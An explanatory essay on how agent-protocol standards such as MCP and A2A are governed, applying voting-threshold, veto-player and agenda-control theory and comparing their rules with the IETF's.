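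Easier bargaining may also mean more frequent changes, and some members will struggle to keep up. Buchanan and Tullock define costs for each individual, so they can differ between members of the same network. If *h* measures how much an unwelcome change hurts a member, the external cost becomes *h*(10 − *k*)² and the best threshold becomes 10*h*/(*h* + *d*). An airline with its own engineers and negotiating agents might have *h* = 1 and *d* = 0.25, in which case it would choose eight votes and bear a total cost of 20. The owner of a small hotel reads the proposals herself and pays a contractor whenever the protocol changes. If her values are *h* = 4 and *d* = 1, she would also choose eight votes, but her total cost would be 80.

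Now suppose proposals arrive so often that following them quadruples her *d* as well. Her best threshold drops to five votes, and her cost rises to 200. Since no other threshold would lower that cost, she needs a limit on how often the rules change.

Agreement may also come easily because the voters are alike. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that similar people can meet stricter thresholds more easily but need them less, since they rarely want to harm one another. Agents that share a model could agree as easily as similar people do and still have conflicting interests. Because they tend to make the same mistakes, an eight-vote threshold would also give less protection.

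Buchanan and Tullock find that both costs are high at every threshold when a group's members really are divided, and they advise such groups to decide fewer things together. The booking network could follow this advice by fixing the format of an offer and letting each seller set its own cancellation terms. Travel agencies would then have to compare different terms for every seller, which might cost them more than a bad common rule would.

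### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, offers evidence on what makes agreement slow. Its working groups discuss drafts by email and at three meetings a year. A draft advances when the group's chair finds "rough consensus", which has no exact definition but means support from well over 51% of active participants. A steering group then reviews the draft and invites comments from the whole IETF.

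Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether commercial conflict slowed this process. He collected 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 from the IETF's public archives. He studied the 2,601 drafts, from 249 groups, that had at least one revision, and measured delay as the number of days between a draft's first and last versions. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days.

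Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net in the year before a draft arrived. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing this ratio with delay could mislead, because commercially important drafts may also be technically harder. He therefore used the working groups' informational and experimental papers as a control. These go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If difficult technology or a slow chair caused the delays, both types of document should slow down.

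In a comparison of 773 standards with 393 control papers, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to the control papers for each additional percentage point of commercial participation. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The effect was strongest in areas such as applications, where technology was changing quickly and firms had products to protect.

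Some authors may have avoided a fight over a contested draft by publishing it as an experimental paper, which would make the two types less comparable. To address this, Simcoe checked the first version of each document for words such as "must", which suggest that its authors intended to write a standard. The estimate rose to 12.3 days, though with a much wider margin of error. When he compared only documents from the same working group, it fell to 5.4 days. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in every estimate.

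The study is a limited guide for agent protocols. The IETF kept the same consensus rule throughout, so the data cannot show the effect of a higher or lower threshold. Simcoe did not measure how much the delays harmed users, and in his model some delay is useful because the technology improves while the members argue. He also studied people who wrote their own emails, rather than agents writing on their behalf. But he attributed the delays to the money at stake, and firms that send agents to negotiate will have just as much at stake.

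Agents might shorten such disputes by making compensation easier to arrange. In Simcoe's model, delay falls when the winner can compensate the losers with concessions worth nearly as much to them as the winner gives up. If a new message format suits firm B's software and not firm A's, their agents could work out what the change would cost firm A and agree that firm B will pay part of it. Members with little to trade would gain less. Drafts by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, and Simcoe suggests that these authors had fewer concessions to offer. The small hotel also has little to trade.

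The IETF has slowed further since then. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The documents did not get longer, and no measure of their complexity was strongly correlated with the delay. Email traffic stayed near 130,000 messages a year for about a decade while the IETF published fewer documents, so the number of messages per document rose. Easy communication has evidently not been enough to make agreement fast.

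*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) found a similar average of three years and four months. Documents spent two years and ten months of that in the working group, where members do most of their negotiating. Huitema warns that his sample had only 20 documents. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) puts the time at six to eight years, about twice the average in either count.

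### Veto players

A threshold sets how many members must agree, but some procedures also specify which ones. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis defines veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A group counts as agreeing when a majority of its members do. In the United States, for example, a bill normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

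Suppose the buyers and the sellers in the booking network can each veto changes to the refund period, which is now fourteen days, and each side prefers periods closer to its ideal. The buyers' ideal is four days, so they would accept anything shorter than fourteen. The sellers' ideal is ten days, so they would accept anything between six and fourteen. A change can therefore pass only if the new period is between six and fourteen days.

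A third veto player can reduce this range. If payment firms gain a veto and their ideal is thirteen days, they will accept only periods between twelve and fourteen. If their ideal is fifteen, no change can pass, because they want a longer period and the other two want a shorter one. If their ideal is eight, the range stays the same, because they would accept every change that the sellers accept. A new veto player's effect on the rules therefore depends on its preferences as well as its power to refuse. In the later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes more stable as veto players grow more numerous or further apart in their views.

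He also argues that this stability makes judges and officials more independent. The refund clause does not cover the flight that a storm delayed by three days, so the steward's panel must choose a refund period for long delays. Suppose it chooses eight days and both sides have the same ideals as before. Buyers want a shorter period and sellers a longer one, so they cannot agree on a replacement and the ruling stands. The panel can choose any period from four to ten days without being overruled. If payment firms with an ideal of thirteen also have a veto, the upper limit rises to thirteen. Members who add vetoes to protect themselves from one another therefore give more power to whoever interprets the rules.

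A voting threshold determines how large a group must be to block a change, without naming any member as a veto player. If a change needs eight votes out of ten, any three members can block it by voting against it.

### Entrenched rules and the weakest route

An entrenched rule is harder to change than other rules, or cannot be changed at all. Buchanan and Tullock's model supports entrenching rules whose change could cause severe losses. They expect people to insist on near-unanimous agreement before a group can alter established property rights, even though this makes bargaining harder. In their example, owners of 20% of the nearby property in some American cities could block an exception to the zoning rules, so an exception needed the consent of the owners of about 80%.

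Being important does not by itself make a rule harder to change. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber gives the example of the Canadian Bill of Rights of 1960. It was an ordinary statute, so without special measures, any later statute would have overridden it wherever the two conflicted.

A high threshold for changing a rule may give little protection if the threshold itself is easier to change. Suppose a network of ten members requires eight votes to raise fees, but only six to change the voting procedure. Six members who want higher fees can first vote to lower the fee threshold to six, then raise the fees. In general, if a rule needs *t*₀ votes to change, the clause that sets *t*₀ needs *t*₁, and the clause that sets *t*₁ needs *t*₂, a determined group needs only the smallest of these numbers. Having to change the threshold first does give opponents a warning and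 some time to organise.

The weakness in the booking protocol is that the steward's board can change the voting procedure alone, even though changing the refund duty takes the votes of two thirds of about a hundred firms. If a simple majority of firms fills every seat, 51 firms can elect a board that lowers the threshold to 51. Even fewer would be needed if 99 firms voted in nine groups of eleven, with each group electing one director. Six votes in each of five groups would elect a majority of the board, so 30 firms could rewrite the procedure for all 99.

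A clause that protects a rule must also protect itself. If a charter states only that nobody may amend the refund rule, members can repeal that sentence and then amend the rule. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives a wording that prevents this: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". A less rigid version would require eight votes to change either the rule or the clause.

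### Whether an amendment rule can change itself

Suber explored such rules in *Nomic*, a game he designed in which changing the rules is a move. It first appeared in *Scientific American* in 1982, and researchers have since had language models play similar games. Players take turns proposing rule changes, and everyone votes on them. Some of the opening rules are labelled immutable, but a unanimous vote can make one of them mutable, after which players can amend it like any other. At first every change needs unanimity. After two rounds, a simple majority is enough unless the players have decided otherwise.

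The game allows changes to the rules about changing rules, but some philosophers have doubted that a legal system can do the same. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave the best-known argument. Suppose a charter requires at least eight votes for any amendment, and the members use eight votes to lower the requirement to six. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. Since a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premises, Ross held that an amendment rule could not be the source of its own replacement.

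One reply is that the two rules apply at different times, the eight-vote rule until the amendment took effect and the six-vote rule since then. Suber also rejects Ross's starting point. He accepts that logicians can model the law, but he denies in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that a model can make an established legal practice unlawful. He writes in *Preface to the Print Edition* that people deal with such paradoxes "without much ado" when they arise in law.

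Under Suber's own theory, which he calls direct acceptance, a changed amendment rule is valid because the people who live under it accept it, whether or not anyone can derive it from the old rule. This resembles Hart's account of the rule of recognition. In the booking network, an amended voting procedure would be valid once the firms treated votes under it as binding.

A change that breaks the old rule could also become valid if people accept it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment. The Constitution that replaced them took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, and people accepted it. Suppose a network's charter required eight votes to amend, but six members announced a new one. If everyone's software followed the new text, the eight-vote rule would no longer govern anything. Entrenching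 a rule therefore works only if enough members will refuse to follow an unlawful change.

### Three changes to the booking protocol

Changes to the booking protocol differ in how much harm they can do and how urgent they are, so a single threshold will not suit all of them. Here is one possible scheme for a hundred firms, with illustrative figures.

| Change | Who must agree | Delay before it takes effect | Expiry |
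|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent security fix | Three of five members of a security team | None | 30 days, unless the firms ratify it |
| New fee | Two thirds of all firms, including a majority of buyers and a majority of sellers | One year | Three years |
| Change in who may vote | Nine tenths of all firms | Until after the next board election | None |

Suppose somebody discovers that outsiders can forge booking confirmations, and that the forgeries cost the network €20,000 a day. A sixty-day comment period would cost €1.2 million and reveal the flaw to potential attackers. If an immediate fix has a 30% chance of containing a €500,000 error that the comment period would have caught, skipping the comment period has an expected cost of €150,000. The network should therefore act at once. Waiting would cost less only if the flaw cost less than €2,500 a day.

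These figures justify an emergency power, which lets a small group change a rule without the usual vote. Its main danger is that the group decides what counts as an emergency. For example, the security team might present a rule that shuts out rival registries as a safety measure. The charter can reduce this danger by limiting the team to blocking or correcting specific messages, but an unforeseen attack may require a response that the limit forbids.

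If an emergency fix has an expiry date, it lapses unless the firms ratify it. If ratification needs two thirds of 100 firms, 34 can let a good fix lapse, perhaps to bargain for something else. A simple majority rule would make this harder, but it would also let 51 firms make an emergency fix permanent when the ordinary procedure requires 67. Expiry also works less well for software than for statutes, because once the firms have rebuilt their agents around the fix, restoring the old format may cost more than keeping a bad new one.

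A new fee is rarely urgent, and it moves money from one party to another. Suppose the network has 60 sellers and 40 buyers, and the steward proposes a fee that only buyers will pay. If the fee needs only a two-thirds vote, the sellers can pass it with the support of seven buyers. The uncertainty in Buchanan and Tullock's argument is missing here, because sellers know they will not pay. They concede that their analysis fits badly where members fall into predictable, lasting camps and one is dominant. If the fee also needs a majority of each camp, at least 21 buyers must agree. However, this adds another way to block the fee, which could leave the steward without money for maintenance.

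Another solution is to require every member to pay any fee at the same rate. Buchanan and Tullock argue that groups can accept lower thresholds when their decisions must apply generally, because a majority then cannot easily shift the costs onto a minority. But a large airline may hardly notice a fee of €1,000 a month that would drive out a small hotel, so the amount would have to depend on the value of each firm's bookings.

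The one-year delay gives firms time to leave before they pay the fee, so it most helps firms that have an alternative. It also leaves the steward short of money for a year. The three-year expiry makes the steward justify the fee to the members again, but makes it harder to hire engineers on long contracts.

A change in who may vote affects every later decision, and the firms that lose their votes cannot help to reverse it. Suppose a network of 100 firms could make such a change by a two-thirds vote. A group of 67 firms could remove the other 33 from the electorate. Then 45 of those 67 could remove 22 more, and 30 of those 45 could remove another 15. After three lawful votes, 30 firms would control the network. With a threshold of nine tenths, 73 firms would still have a vote after three such votes.

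Such a high threshold also protects earlier exclusions. The small hotel that joined without a vote would need the support of 90 firms to get one, and any eleven could block it. This is a serious objection because, as North observed, powerful parties tend to write the formal rules, and entrenchment would preserve whatever advantages they gave themselves. The charter could require nine tenths to take votes away and only two thirds to grant them, but a large firm could then register dozens of subsidiaries and persuade its allies to give them votes.

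Delaying a change to who can vote until after the next board election serves a different purpose from giving notice of a fee. Firms that vote today on who will vote next year know less about which side the change will help than they would if it took effect immediately. This restores some of the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock rely on, although a firm that is certain to remain large will have little of it. The drawback is that an unfair electorate chooses one more board.

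All these protections can fail if the clauses that create them are too easy to amend. If 67 firms can amend the nine-tenths rule, they can lower the threshold and then change the rules it protected. Similarly, unless the charter forbids the security team to alter its own powers, three people could declare an emergency and extend the thirty-day limit indefinitely.

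## Who may propose, block and appoint in today's agent protocols

A voting threshold matters only once somebody has put a proposal to a vote, and the result depends heavily on who chose the voters. MCP, A2A and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts both, publish their rules on who may make proposals and who appoints the voters. The IETF is a useful comparison because its rules give ordinary participants more power.

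### How a change gets into MCP

The Model Context Protocol's governance document divides the people who work on the protocol into four ranks. Contributors report problems and submit changes. Maintainers each look after one part of the project, such as the software development kit for one programming language. Core Maintainers steer the specification and can overrule Maintainers by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by Maintainers or Core Maintainers, and the project describes their role with the half-joking open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

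The Model Context Protocol project introduced this structure in July 2025, together with the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes a significant change and the reasons for it. Suppose an engineer at firm A wants every tool description to state how long a user has to undo an action, so that agents know when a booking becomes final. Under the project's *SEP Guidelines*, she can publish a draft immediately, but formal review starts only if a working group, a team responsible for one area of the protocol, agrees to sponsor it. If she finds no sponsor within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close the draft. She could try to start a new working group, but under the project's rules for roles, she would need the backing of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer.

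Once a group agrees, one person sponsors the proposal on its behalf and controls its progress between stages. The engineer also needs a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments. If they accept it, the engineer writes the text for the specification, someone writes an automated test of the new behaviour, and the sponsor marks the proposal final.

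The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, as published on the official website, set no voting threshold. A copy on another website, apparently a later version, requires more than half of all Core Maintainers to vote in favour during a recorded seven-day vote. In that version, release managers also decide the order in which Core Maintainers consider proposals, first by how well each fits the project's roadmap and then by how long it has been ready. Voting must end before a freeze date ahead of each release, so Firm A's proposal could have wide support and still miss the release because other proposals fit the roadmap better.

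The largest recent change went through an earlier form of this process. MCP names its versions by date, and version 2026-07-28 removed the handshake, an opening exchange in which the agent's software and the server agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the server could then issue a session number, which the agent's software had to include in every later request. Suppose firm B uses three identical machines to answer seat enquiries. If the handshake reached one machine and the next request reached another, the second machine would not recognise the session number and the request would fail, unless firm B kept the machines synchronised. Every request now includes the protocol version and features, so any machine can answer it.

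Hefner and Roth (2025) wrote the proposal to remove the handshake, and Core Maintainer Kurtis Van Gent sponsored it. In an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Van Gent argued that the change would also simplify debugging, because developers could inspect each request on its own. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (2026), Peter Alexander, another Core Maintainer, proposed removing the session number as well, and he sponsored the proposal himself.

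The project released the new version 405 days after the recorded start of Hefner and Roth's proposal and 139 days after the start of Alexander's. Both proposals took much less time than a typical IETF document. Alexander did not have to persuade anyone else to sponsor his proposal, but his shorter wait doesn't prove favouritism, since sessions had already been causing trouble for more than a year.

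The change also created work for people who had no vote. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, joked that a server written a few months earlier now looked old-fashioned. According to BestHub's *Why MCP’s New Stateless Design Eliminates Session Stores and Handshakes*, the developers of the software kits had about ten weeks between the locked draft and the release to adapt.

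### Who can amend MCP's governance

Changing MCP's governance document is harder than changing the protocol. Only a Lead Maintainer may propose an amendment. Others have at least five days to comment, and two thirds of all Core Maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote. LF Projects, LLC, the company through which the non-profit Linux Foundation hosts MCP, must also consent. The governance document sets no criteria for the company's decision.

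As of 3 December 2026, MCP had two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers. The document lists the leads separately but also includes them in the Core Maintainer group, so "two thirds" could mean six votes out of eight or four out of six.

| | Leads counted (8 voters) | Leads not counted (6 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to amend | 6 | 4 |
| Needed from the other six if both leads agree | 4 | 4 |
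| Needed from the other six if the leads disagree | 5 | 4 |
| How many of the other six can block both leads | 3 | 3 |

The readings lead to different results only if the leads disagree. Under the later copy of the SEP guidelines, the leads count in votes on SEPs, so they probably count in votes on amendments too. A lead who opposed an amendment might also be able to veto it, because the veto covers any decision by Core Maintainers and the amendment rule makes no exception.

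At least three of the eight work for Anthropic, including both leads. The Model Context Protocol blog describes Delimarsky as an Anthropic employee and Clare Liguori as an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) identifies Soria Parra and Paul Carleton as Anthropic staff and Nick Cooper as an OpenAI employee. The remaining three are Alexander, Van Gent and Caitie McCaffrey. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) found that everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight companies in AAIF's top membership tier.

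If the leads count, three Anthropic employees voting together can block any amendment, because it needs six votes and there are only five other voters. Those three could not block a SEP by votes alone, since five votes are enough to pass one. Four employees could, and Alexander may be the fourth. His GitHub username ends in "-ant", as Soria Parra's does, but that is only a hint that he works at Anthropic.

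MCP had no amendment procedure when Soria Parra (2025) proposed one in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*. He wrote and sponsored the rule himself. He argued that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the governance unstable, and that the leads were the most invested in the project. He also considered a thirty-day comment period excessive, since the Core Maintainers met every two weeks. His worry about constant proposals is reasonable, but a less restrictive rule could address it, such as letting any three Core Maintainers propose an amendment together.

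The rules on replacing a lead may be easier to change than the rest. Soria Parra intended them for the governance document, but they now appear in the Model Context Protocol project's Contributor Ladder, which defines each role. An ordinary SEP can change the Ladder. The later copy of the SEP guidelines applies the stricter amendment procedure to any proposal that "amends governance", but it is unclear whether that includes a change to these rules. The leads could veto the change under either procedure.

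### What the right to propose is worth

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals reach a vote. In the standard model, published by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978, one party makes a proposal, and voters can only accept it or keep the status quo.

Suppose the booking network is deciding what percentage of bookings must go through the steward's own registry, which is now 20%. The steward would prefer 80%, and only the steward may make proposals. The decisive voter, whose vote determines whether a proposal passes, would prefer 45%. Since 20% is 25 points below her ideal, she accepts any increase up to 70%, which is 25 points above it. The steward therefore proposes 70% and gets it. If any firm could propose amendments, one could offer 45%, which the decisive voter would prefer to every alternative.

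In general, if the status quo *q* is below the decisive voter's ideal *m*, she accepts any proposal from *q* to 2*m* − *q*. A steward whose own ideal is above *m* proposes that ideal or 2*m* − *q*, whichever is lower.

| Status quo | What the decisive voter accepts | Outcome if the steward wants 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 85 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 to 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 to 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 to 60 | 60, because the steward proposes nothing |

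A worse status quo helps the steward because voters will accept more to escape it. When the status quo is higher than voters want, the steward can keep it there by doing nothing.

The voting threshold determines which voter is decisive. Suppose eight voters need six votes to pass an amendment, as MCP's Core Maintainers probably do. Only two of them can propose, and both want 80. The others want 65, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 30, and the status quo is 20. The proposers need the support of the member who wants 45, who will accept up to 70 because that is no further from 45 than the status quo is. If five votes were enough, the decisive voter would be the member who wants 50, and the proposers could get 80.

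The model assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but Core Maintainers meet every two weeks and could reject 70 in the hope of a better offer, or announce during the comment period that they will. The leads may also want the same things as everyone else. Neither point weakens the leads' power to prevent a change by not proposing it. Even if all six of the others wanted a procedure for removing a lead, they could not vote on one until a lead proposed it. Bucknall and colleagues also object that only two people can begin any reform to make MCP's leadership more accountable.

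Nobody has this much control over SEPs. Anyone can draft one, including one that competes with a proposal they dislike. However, a competing SEP also needs a sponsor and a place in the queue, so working groups and release managers can delay it.

### Who chooses the voters

The leads also appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The other Core Maintainers can nominate a candidate by majority vote, but the leads must approve the choice and can appoint someone without a nomination.

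The leads' power to appoint and remove members weakens the two-thirds requirement. Suppose both leads and three of the other six members support an amendment, and three oppose it. If the leads count toward the two-thirds, the amendment has five votes out of eight and needs six. The leads could pass it by removing one opponent, which would make the vote five out of seven, or by appointing one supporter, which would make it six out of nine. If the leads do not count, they would have to remove two opponents or appoint three supporters.

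Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused these powers. The Contributor Ladder lists misconduct and long inactivity as grounds for removing someone from a role, after "appropriate review". The governance document lets the leads remove Core Maintainers but mentions no grounds for doing so. LF Projects is the main outside check on an amendment, because it could refuse consent if the leads changed the membership to win a vote.

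Lead Maintainers hold their role for life. If one leaves, the remaining lead chooses the successor. The Core Maintainers can declare a lead unable to serve only if the lead cannot give notice, so they cannot use this rule against an active lead. PyTorch, a machine-learning project with a similar structure, allows a supermajority of its core maintainers to remove the lead.

### Company seats in A2A

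A March 2026 copy of the Agent2Agent (A2A) governance file lists eight companies with seats on the protocol's Technical Steering Committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time. The committee oversees the specification, and it appoints and removes the maintainers who can change the project's files.

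Most changes do not reach the committee. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how maintainers approve routine changes themselves and send disputed ones to a vote in which only committee members' votes are binding. An electronic vote requires five of the eight members to agree. At a meeting, four members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could settle a question if only four attended.

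This arrangement covers an eighteen-month startup phase. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced the project's formation on 23 June 2025, so the phase runs until about 23 December 2026. The committee should then adopt a "steady state" composition, perhaps through elections. But the committee chooses the method, so the eight companies could decide to keep their seats.

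A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) does not appear to have changed the committee. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and AAIF launched under the same foundation that December with MCP as one of its first projects. A2A joined AAIF in August 2026. AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) appeared on 17 August, and the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) on 27 August. Both refer to neutral governance, but neither mentions a change to the committee's seats. AAIF's announcement describes its projects as "governed in the same way", which is hard to reconcile with MCP's lifetime roles for individuals and A2A's seats for companies.

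### The foundation that hosts both protocols

AAIF's members pay fees that vary by membership tier. Bucknall and colleagues list its eight platinum members as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one representative to the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects, and one to the technical committee, which oversees technical direction. Gold members share one board seat and have none on the technical committee. Silver and associate members have no seat on either.

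Nalley, who chairs the board and works for AWS, wrote that filling the gold seat strengthened "inclusive, community-driven governance". He also named eighteen companies among the new gold members, so at least that many share the seat. The same number would have three seats at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and six at the PyTorch Foundation, two other Linux Foundation bodies.

The charter also limits who can gain influence later. It caps platinum membership at eight, and the same eight companies have held those places since launch. For the first three years, which end in December 2028, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto an amendment to the charter, an increase in the cap or the approval of a new project. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the three companies with this veto. They found neither the cap nor the veto in the other two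 foundations.

Joining AAIF put A2A under a board whose members differ from those of A2A's own committee. Google, Microsoft and AWS have seats on both. Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM sit on A2A's committee but have no board seats of their own, and Anthropic and OpenAI sit only on the board. If the A2A committee's rules still apply, the board cannot rewrite A2A's specification, but it can influence the project through the budget.

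Some people also hold roles in both MCP and AAIF. One of MCP's leads chairs AAIF's technical committee, a Core Maintainer co-chairs it, and another Core Maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. Someone who disagrees with MCP's leaders and appeals to the foundation may therefore find some of the same people there.

### How the IETF fills and empties its seats

The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can take part in its working groups. Each year it picks ten volunteers by lot for a nominating committee. Volunteers must qualify through participation, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. The committee appoints most of the IETF's leaders, including the steering group that approves standards. Most leaders serve two-year terms.

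Participants can also remove a leader early. If twenty people who meet the participation test sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same way as the nominating committee. The recall committee can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority, or eight votes out of ten.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Lead Maintainers | The remaining lead | Nobody, while the lead can still give notice |
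| MCP Core Maintainers | The Lead Maintainers | The Lead Maintainers |
| A2A steering committee | Eight companies, one seat each | The company that appointed the person |
| AAIF governing board | Eight platinum companies, one seat each; gold members share one | No procedure open to the wider community |
| IETF steering group | Ten participants, chosen by lot | A recall committee, also chosen by lot |

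A random draw can produce a lopsided committee, but it makes lasting control difficult. Suppose the booking network used this system and half of a large pool of volunteers worked for big sellers. Those sellers would have about a 38% chance of filling six or more of the ten places in any one year, but only about a 5% chance of doing so three years in a row. If big sellers supplied most of the volunteers, they would usually have a majority. A company can improve its odds by paying more employees to attend meetings.

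Critics of the IETF object that companies pay some participants to work on standards full time, although all participants formally take part as individuals. Bucknall and colleagues cite research finding that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts between 2010 and 2019. They also cite criticism that the IETF's confrontational working style discourages non-profit organisations. They use the IETF as evidence that a technical body can let its participants choose and remove its leaders, but they do not recommend copying it.

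### Does open entry spread influence?

One way to limit corporate control would be to have no committee. Wang and Zhang compared A2A with ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for identifying AI agents and recording their reputations. Participants discuss ERC-8004 on a public forum and advance it by rough consensus, without formal votes. Nobody needs approval to use it, and developers launched its registries on Ethereum in January 2026, although the proposal was still officially a draft that March.

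Wang and Zhang collected 6,030 public posts and comments about the two standards. After removing very short entries and those by bots, they had 4,323, of which 142 were about ERC-8004 and 4,181 were about A2A. They linked two people if both had posted in the same thread. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally these links were distributed among participants. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of links and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of them.

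The coefficients were similar, at 0.804 for ERC-8004 and 0.779 for A2A. The three most connected people had 32.3% of the links in ERC-8004 and 14.9% in A2A. Two of A2A's three worked for Google and one for Microsoft, while ERC-8004's three came from smaller blockchain organisations. Wang and Zhang conclude that a small elite leads both discussions. In ERC-8004, influence goes to people with the time and reputation to keep taking part, and newcomers have no formal way to challenge them.

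These figures measure participation in discussion, not power. Only committee members have a binding vote on A2A, regardless of how much anyone posts on GitHub. The A2A records leave out committee meetings and private talks between companies. Of the 771 A2A participants, 333 shared no thread with anyone else, which raises the coefficient. The ERC-8004 network had only 67 people, so a few very active members could change its figure considerably.

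Wang and Zhang also used a language model to label each entry by type of argument, position and other features. It classed 25.4% of A2A entries as arguments about process, compared with 13.9% for ERC-8004. In a separate language-model analysis, trust and security accounted for 34.5% of ERC-8004 entries and 4.0% of A2A entries. These percentages depend on how the models classified the entries. The Gini coefficients do not, because they are calculated from links based on who posted where.

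Wang and Zhang tested the labels by comparing the results from four models. Agreement between the models was moderate, at 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the models produced almost perfectly matching labels when they repeated the task, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Wang and Zhang checked the employers of all the ERC-8004 participants and the 38 most active A2A contributors by hand, and had the model infer most of the others, so estimates of each company's participation are less reliable than those for the most active people.

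One result reversed when Wang and Zhang repeated their study with new labels and 33 more Ethereum standards. At first, the largest connected group contained 33% of ERC-8004 participants and 53% of A2A participants. In the repeat, it contained 92% of participants in the Ethereum standards and 29% in A2A. Both studies used the same A2A records, so the fall from 53% to 29% probably comes from how Wang and Zhang processed them. They suggest that Ethereum's participants discuss matters in public while A2A's companies settle them in private, which may still be true. The repeat again found unequal participation.

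### The charge of corporate capture

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP's structure allows corporate capture, in which companies steer a body meant to serve everyone towards their own interests. Lead Maintainers could favour their employer's models, block features that would help competitors or refuse a security measure their employer did not want.

MCP's defenders can point out that its roles belong to individuals, not their employers. Delimarsky worked for Microsoft before he joined Anthropic, and he would remain a Lead Maintainer if he changed employers again. AWS cannot take away Liguori's role in MCP, though it can replace its representative on A2A's committee at any time. The project also expects Maintainers to put its interests ahead of their employers'. When a dispute within a working group reaches the Core Maintainers, the one who settles it must not share an employer with either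 side.

When seats belong to individuals, employers cannot recall the employees who hold them, but this does not limit how many seats one company's employees can hold. No company has more than one of the eight votes on A2A's committee, whereas Anthropic's employees have at least three of the eight votes in MCP, as well as both vetoes. An employer that does not control a seat can still influence the employee who holds it through pay and promotion.

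MCP's rules against capture apply mostly at the lower ranks. A new Member, the rank just above Contributor, normally needs two sponsors from different organisations, a rule the project adopted to prevent "organizational capture". But a Core Maintainer or lead can sponsor a Member alone, and a new Core Maintainer may need only the leads' support. Limiting the number of Core Maintainers from one company would address the problem more directly, but it would exclude some qualified people, and the project would have to decide what happens when someone changes jobs.

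Expertise is a better reason for keeping the group small. People who had run MCP on many machines understood why sessions were causing trouble, and a larger committee might have taken longer to remove sessions. The project also limits the number of Core Maintainers to keep its design coherent. Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control might help security, since leaders could impose protections that separate companies would be slow to adopt. Expertise justifies letting experienced people make technical decisions, but it doesn't justify making those people impossible to remove. PyTorch has a procedure for removing its lead, and the IETF's nominating committee consists of experienced participants.

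In January 2026 the MCP project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive pages inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, partly from OpenAI's software. This is evidence against control by Anthropic alone, but it does not rule out a small group of large companies cooperating at everyone else's expense.

In April 2026, the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits passed a command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the file could run harmful code. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start. Although Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation four months earlier, it still answered for the protocol. It replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, and that application developers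 should add their own safeguards. Anthropic may have been protecting itself, but an independent engineer might have given the same answer, because the fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developers adapted it.

Unhappy users have the right to fork MCP, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival could succeed, partly because many companies that might support one already back MCP through AAIF.

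Published votes would be better evidence of capture than the charters. The case would be much stronger if Core Maintainers from the same company usually voted differently but voted together when their employer had money at stake. The later version of the SEP guidelines requires a recorded vote on every proposal, so outsiders may eventually be able to check this. They would also need to know which proposals never reached a vote.

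## Who counts as a member, and how votes are weighed

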